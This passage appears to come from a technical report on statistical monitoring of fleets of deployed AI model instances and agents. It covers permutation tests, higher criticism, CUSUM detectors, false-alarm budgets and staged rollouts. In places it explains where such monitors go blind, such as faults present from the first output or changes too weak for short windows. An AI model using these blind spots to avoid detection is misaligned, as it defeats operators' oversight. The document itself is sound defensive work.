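With a cut-off of 2, the procedure uses 444,000 outputs and identifies nearly ten of the 12 faulty instances. Spreading those outputs evenly over the fleet and testing once with a Bonferroni correction would have identified about two. Giving all 2,000 instances 800 outputs each would have taken 1.6 million outputs.

A stricter cut-off leaves fewer instances to retest but misses more faulty ones in the first test. It also weakens the second test, because the faulty instances become a large share of the shortlist and raise the mean they are compared with. An operator with a very short list should add fresh outputs from some randomly chosen instances outside it, or from a trusted copy.

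The second test needs new outputs, not the first 200. A healthy instance reaches the shortlist by scoring high by chance, so its first average is, on average, 2.4 standard errors above the true mean. If the operator retested the old scores and corrected for 55 tests without accounting for this selection, about 1.8 healthy instances would pass, and the chance of naming at least one healthy instance as faulty would be 84% instead of 5%.

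Combining the old and new outputs doesn't remove the bias, even though it gives 1,000 outputs per instance. The healthy instances' combined averages would still be about 1.1 standard errors too high, and the chance of a false name would be about 41%, compared with about 4% using the new outputs alone. The last three figures assume that the operator knows the healthy mean. Magnani and colleagues demonstrate a similar bias when an analyst tries several classifiers and tests on one data set and keeps the most impressive result.

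The fault also has to last until the second round. If a server restarts or an agent begins a new conversation in between, a real fault may vanish and the instance will look healthy. The operator should therefore keep shortlisted instances running unchanged while collecting the new outputs, unless the suspected fault is dangerous.

### Wrong names and missed faults

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. The formula from Butucea and colleagues treats a wrong name and a missed fault as equally bad. If a wrong name costs $c$ times as much as a missed fault, comparing the expected costs gives a threshold of

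$$\frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\left(c\left(\frac ns - 1\right)\right).$$

If missing a faulty instance is as bad as flagging a healthy one, the threshold for 12 faulty instances shifted by 3 standard errors is 3.2. On average, five faulty instances and 1.4 healthy ones would be above it.

Restarting a replica does little harm, while a faulty replica with sticky routing keeps giving bad answers to the same users. If a missed fault is 50 times as harmful as a needless restart, the threshold falls to 1.9. The operator would then restart about 57 healthy replicas and 10 faulty ones, or 3.4% of the fleet, and could do this in small groups without interrupting the service.

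Stopping an agent in the middle of a long task may destroy hours of good work. If naming a healthy agent is ten times as bad as missing a faulty one, the threshold rises to 4.0. Only two of the 12 faulty agents would exceed it, and a healthy one would exceed it in about 7% of fleets. In this case, collecting a second round of outputs would help much more than refining the threshold.

The operator won't know exactly how many instances are faulty or how large the shift is, so these thresholds are only guides. When someone must investigate each named instance, Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the FDR because it limits the share of investigations that are wasted. The operator can also reduce the harm from wrongly naming an instance, for example by pausing a suspicious agent and saving its state so that it can resume if a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

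## Repeating the test as new outputs arrive

An operator monitoring a fleet will rerun the test on each new hour or day of outputs, and every run can raise a false alarm. On a healthy fleet, a test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year if it runs daily and about 438 if it runs hourly.

### Choosing a level from the tolerable number of false alarms

New York City's health department has scanned disease reports for local outbreaks every day since 2014, mostly with a permutation test. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024) measures each signal by its recurrence interval, which is 1 divided by the p-value. In a daily test, chance alone produces a signal with a recurrence interval of 100 days or more about once in 100 days. The department's system reports any signal that reaches 100 days, but its staff consider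 signals below one year weak and only those above five years strong.

A fleet operator can start from the number of false alarms it will tolerate and work back to the level. The p-value can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, so the level also determines the smallest usable number of shuffles:

| Tolerated false alarms | Daily level | Shuffles needed | Hourly level | Shuffles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
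| One per 100 days on average | 1/100 | 99 | 1/2,400 | 2,399 |
| One per year on average | 1/365 | 364 | 1/8,760 | 8,759 |
| 5% chance of any in a year | 1/7,300 | 7,299 | 1/175,200 | 175,199 |

An operator that tests five kinds of score at once has to divide the level of each test by five. According to the review *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, disease surveillance commonly uses 999 shuffles and a daily level of 0.1%, which gives one false alarm about every 2.7 years.

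The test rarely needs to run all its shuffles when the fleet is healthy. With 8,759 shuffles and a level of 1/8,760, it raises an alarm only if every shuffle gives a value below the real one, so the program can stop at the first shuffle that doesn't. A healthy fleet then needs only about ten shuffles on average, plus the separate set that estimates how often rows pass each threshold. But the test would miss 39% of faults whose p-value from all orderings is half the level, because a single shuffle that reaches the real value prevents an alarm. Using up to 87,599 shuffles and stopping at the tenth that reaches the real value reduces the misses to about 3%, and healthy hours still need only about 100 shuffles on average.

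*Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) develops more flexible ways to save shuffles when there are many tests, but no method can save them when there is a fault. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* measures evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets that each new shuffle's statistic will fall short of the observed one. Even a gambler who stakes everything and always wins has only $t+1$ times the starting wealth after $t$ shuffles. An alarm at a level of 1/8,760 requires 8,760 times the starting wealth, so it takes at least 8,759 shuffles.

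Stricter levels also make the test less sensitive. For the maximum test in a fleet of 2,000 with normally distributed averages, the highest average must reach 4.06 standard errors at the 5% level, 4.69 at the daily test's level of 1/365, and 5.30 at the hourly test's level of 1/8,760. To detect the same fault equally often, the daily test needs about a third more scores per instance than a one-off test at 5%, and the hourly test needs about 70% more.

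### How long the window should be

A longer window gives each instance more scores, so it can reveal a weaker fault, but it also takes longer to fill with faulty outputs. Suppose a fault raises every score by $\delta$ standard deviations, and $a$ of the $t$ scores in the window come from after it began. The instance's average then rises by

$$\delta\,\frac{a}{\sqrt t}\ \text{ standard errors}.$$

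The shift is $\delta\sqrt t$ when the whole window is faulty ($a = t$) and half as large when half the window is faulty.

If each instance supplies 50 scores an hour and the window moves forward continuously, a faulty instance's average will be 4 standard errors too high after the following times:

| Fault (standard deviations) | 8-hour window | 24-hour window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | Never | 73 hours |
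| 0.2 | 8 hours | 14 hours | 37 hours |
| 0.4 | 4 hours | 7 hours | 18 hours |

The best window is the shortest one that can reveal the fault, but an operator doesn't know the fault's size in advance. New York's system therefore searches many window lengths in one analysis, from 2 to 30 days for most diseases and up to 60 days for salmonellosis. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn against rerunning an analysis with different limits on cluster size, because this makes the p-values wrong.

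A fleet test can search several time windows. The program calculates separate p-values for the last 8 hours, 24 hours and 7 days, keeps the lowest, and repeats this search on every shuffled table. Shuffling scores only within the same hour keeps daily traffic cycles from affecting the comparison.

### Which guarantees survive repetition

The permutation test is still exact for each window if healthy instances are exchangeable and the operator doesn't choose the window by looking at the result. It is no longer exact if the operator keeps adding outputs until the p-value falls below 5%.

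The expected number of false alarms is at most the number of tests times the level, even when the windows overlap, but overlap makes false alarms come in runs. If a 24-hour window moves forward by one hour, it keeps 23/24 of its data, and a healthy instance's successive averages have a correlation of about 0.96. A second alarm an hour after the first therefore adds little evidence, and an operator who wants independent evidence has to wait for a full window of new outputs.

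Windows that don't overlap give independent p-values if the outputs are independent. With one test a day at level 1/365, the average wait for a false alarm is then at least a year, although the chance of at least one in any given year can be as high as 63%. For overlapping windows, the chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ tests is still at most $m\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the level of each test. The average wait is therefore at least about $1/(2\alpha)$ tests, or half a year in this example.

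A guarantee with no end date eventually requires much stricter tests. To keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm below 5%, the operator could run test number $j$ at a level of $0.05/(j(j+1))$, since these levels add up to 5%. By the 365th test, the level would be about one in 2.7 million.

Repeating the test most affects the false discovery rate of a list of suspects. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any procedure with a finite average wait before a false alarm will eventually raise one in a healthy fleet. All the instances named in that alarm are healthy, so the false discovery rate at the first alarm is 100%. In their simulations of 100 healthy streams over 400 steps, a procedure that limits the rate to 5% at each fixed time named at least one stream in 91% of runs.

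Their remedy is to limit the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. An operator that will report within 400 steps and accepts a false discovery rate of 5% would use a level of 0.05/400 at each step. With this adjustment, the same procedure flagged a healthy stream in only 0.4% of runs. The adjustment also works for lists based on permutation p-values, if each list controls the false discovery rate in its window.

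### Higher criticism as a sequential test

A sequential test carries evidence forward from one window to the next. *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) develops a version of HC that does this. It assumes that all the streams begin healthy and that a few change at the same unknown time.

The first step is to calculate a change statistic for each stream. One option is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If healthy scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fault would raise the mean to $\mu$, the CUSUM of instance $i$ after score $j$ is

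$$C_{ij} = \max\left\{0,\ C_{i,j-1} + \mu\left(X_{ij} - \frac{\mu}{2}\right)\right\}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and the scores 0.2, −0.5, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.4, the CUSUM is 0, 0, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.6. The sum stays near zero while the stream is healthy and climbs after a change, so old healthy scores don't dilute new faulty ones. An operator who can't guess $\mu$ can use a generalised likelihood ratio instead, which is based on the recent stretch of scores whose total is furthest from zero for its length.

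The operator then converts each stream's statistic to a p-value, the chance that a healthy stream would have a statistic at least as high at that time. HC combines the p-values of all the streams, and the operator raises the alarm the first time HC exceeds a fixed threshold.

In theory, the delay follows from the same detection boundary as before. If $r$ is the strength of the fault in a single observation, its strength after $\Delta$ observations is $r\Delta$, so the shortest possible delay in a very large fleet is

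$$\Delta^* = \left\lceil \frac{\rho^*(\beta)}{r} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Gong and colleagues proved that HC attains this delay. For 12 faulty instances out of 2,000 and a fault of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula gives 66 scores per instance. That is an extrapolation, because the theorem covers only monitoring periods much shorter than $\ln n$ observations, and $\ln 2{,}000$ is 7.6. In simulations, the delay also approached its theoretical value slowly as the number of streams grew.

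The researchers compared HC with several other methods, setting each threshold so that the average wait for a false alarm was about 5,000 observations. These are the average delays for a shift of one standard deviation:

| Streams | Changed | HC | Smallest p-value | Mixture of likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 30.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
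| 10,000 | 1 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

(The paper describes the shift as $r = 1$, which by its own formula would be about 3 standard deviations for 100 streams. The delays fit a shift of 1.)

HC was the fastest method when few streams changed, but with 10,000 streams it was only slightly faster than using the smallest p-value. This is probably because a single extreme p-value can make the original HC very large. The printed formula uses a milder version, which could never exceed 5 with 100 streams and the paper's settings. The simulated threshold was 9.93, so the simulations must have used another version, probably the original.

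An average wait of 5,000 observations before a false alarm is also too short for most operators, because at 50 scores an hour it is only about four days. One false alarm a year would require an average wait of 438,000 observations. The detection delay seems to grow only with the logarithm of this wait. For a single stream that shifts by one standard deviation, the longer wait would add roughly nine observations to the delay.

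The method also requires the healthy distribution of every stream, which is a harder problem. With 10,000 streams, one stream can trigger the alarm alone only if its p-value is below about 0.0000007. To estimate such a small probability, an operator would have to collect millions of healthy CUSUM values and measure it directly, or assume a shape for the tail.

The paper has no version calibrated by shuffling, but an operator could build one by shuffling scores between instances within each time step, recomputing every CUSUM from the shuffled scores, and using the resulting tables to calibrate HC. The operator would then not need to know the healthy distribution, but each p-value would be valid only for its own test, as with overlapping windows.

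### Monitors for a single deployed model

Most recent sequential methods for AI systems follow a single stream of outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few answers that people have checked with many that only a model has judged. If the model finds errors in 18% of the checked answers and the true figure is 23%, its estimate is 5 percentage points too low, so a rate of 20% on the unchecked answers is corrected to 25%. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, which was 25% in most of the experiments.

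In one experiment, a small language model began at step 200 to receive questions it couldn't answer. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm around step 500, compared with 530 for a version that used only the checked answers.

The method needs data from a period when the model worked well. It also averages over everything since deployment, so it detects late faults slowly. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and a fault adds 20 points to the error rate after 300 healthy days, the average increase will take another 100 days to exceed it. A single monitor for the whole fleet would dilute a fault in a few instances, while 2,000 separate monitors would have to share the permitted false-alarm rate.

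Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, don't need to choose one score in advance. Their monitor repeatedly updates an estimate of what has changed, and evidence of a change accumulates when that estimate predicts how new outputs differ from a healthy sample. In their experiments, as few as 30 healthy examples were enough to control the average time to a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, go further and allow the distributions before and after the change both to be unknown. But a change detector cannot find an instance that is faulty from its first output, because that instance never changes.

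Long conversations may have no healthy starting period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance declines from the first turn, even in the dialogues meant to represent stable behaviour. In one of its studies, the best detector, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, caught only 6.7% of the changes. Comparing agents with their peers at the same turn avoids this problem if they all decline in the same way.

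### Shuffling the time points

An operator can also look for a change by shuffling time points instead of instances. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* describes tests that compare each coordinate's values before and after many possible change dates. In a fleet, each coordinate would be an instance. One test adds up the evidence from all coordinates, which suits widespread changes, and another uses the coordinate with the strongest evidence, which suits sparse ones. A third combines the two, so the operator doesn't need to know how many instances changed.

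To calibrate the scans, the researchers shuffle the order of the time points but keep all the values from each time point together, so noise that instances share at a given moment doesn't invalidate the test. The test also allows for permanent differences between instances and can detect a fault that affects the whole fleet at once. The paper derives formulas for large samples, but they were noticeably inaccurate at moderate sample sizes.

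The test requires healthy time points to be exchangeable, so a daily cycle in traffic could cause false alarms. It is retrospective, and each repetition is a new test. It excludes possible change times near either end of the data, so it would usually miss a fault that began an hour ago.

New York's outbreak test compares cases across places and times. If a neighbourhood had 3% of the city's earlier cases but has 10% of last week's, the test looks for an outbreak there. The program calibrates the test by shuffling the dates among the cases while keeping the locations fixed. In 2015, the test gave the first signal of the second-largest community outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the United States. An operator could treat flagged outputs as cases and instances as neighbourhoods. Servers that always have slightly more flags for harmless reasons would not cause an alarm, but the test would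 also miss a server that had been faulty all along.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needs a clean starting period? | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation HC | No | A few faulty instances |
| Sequential HC | Yes, to learn every stream's healthy distribution | A few changed instances |
| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | Yes, with some checked answers | One stream, or a fault across all traffic |
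| Monitoring by betting | Yes, but a short one | One stream |
| Shuffling the time points | No separate one, but the data must include time before the change | Few or many changed instances |

### Model updates

An update changes the healthy distribution for every instance. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) assumes that this distribution is known because data from before a change are usually abundant. Right after an update, however, no data from the new distribution exist. When Anthropic made four changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, a monitor that needed two weeks of fresh data after each one would have been ready for only 20 of 47 days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may also be inadequate when deployed agents learn or drift.

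The permutation test needs no stored baseline, but an update during the window can distort it. Suppose an update halfway through the window raises all scores by one standard deviation. If every instance produced half its outputs before the update, shuffling scores across the update makes the resulting averages about 12% too spread out, and the test loses a little power. But if one healthy instance produced 80% of its 200 outputs after the update, its average will look 3.8 standard errors too high. Shuffling scores only within the same hour avoids both problems if all instances have the same number of scores in each hour. Otherwise, the operator can subtract each hour's fleet average from the scores before averaging them for each instance.

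When a monitor needs a new baseline, the operator shouldn't also reset its false-alarm allowance. If a monitor with a 5% lifetime false-alarm rate restarts after each of 100 updates, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 99%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated a monitor for a question-answering system that carried its accumulated evidence through 100 refreshes. Its total false-alarm rate was 4.9%, below its 10% limit.

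### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, the few instances that get an update first can look exactly like a sparse fault. Suppose 40 of 2,000 instances receive a new version that harmlessly raises every score by 0.2 standard deviations, and each instance supplies 200 scores. About 19 instances will lie more than 3 standard errors above the fleet mean, compared with an average of about 2.7 in the shuffled tables. The difference is almost 10 standard deviations of the shuffled count, so an alarm is practically certain.

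The operator can treat versions like any other benign difference in configuration and shuffle scores only among instances that run the same version. An instance that switches during the window should count as two rows, one for each version. The test will be weak for the new version at the start of the rollout and for the old version at the end, because few instances run them at those times.

The operator also needs to compare the versions with each other. If it randomly picks the first 40 instances to update, it can calibrate this comparison by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" among the 2,000 instances. If it instead updated the quietest data centre first, it couldn't tell a fault in the new version from a difference between data centres.
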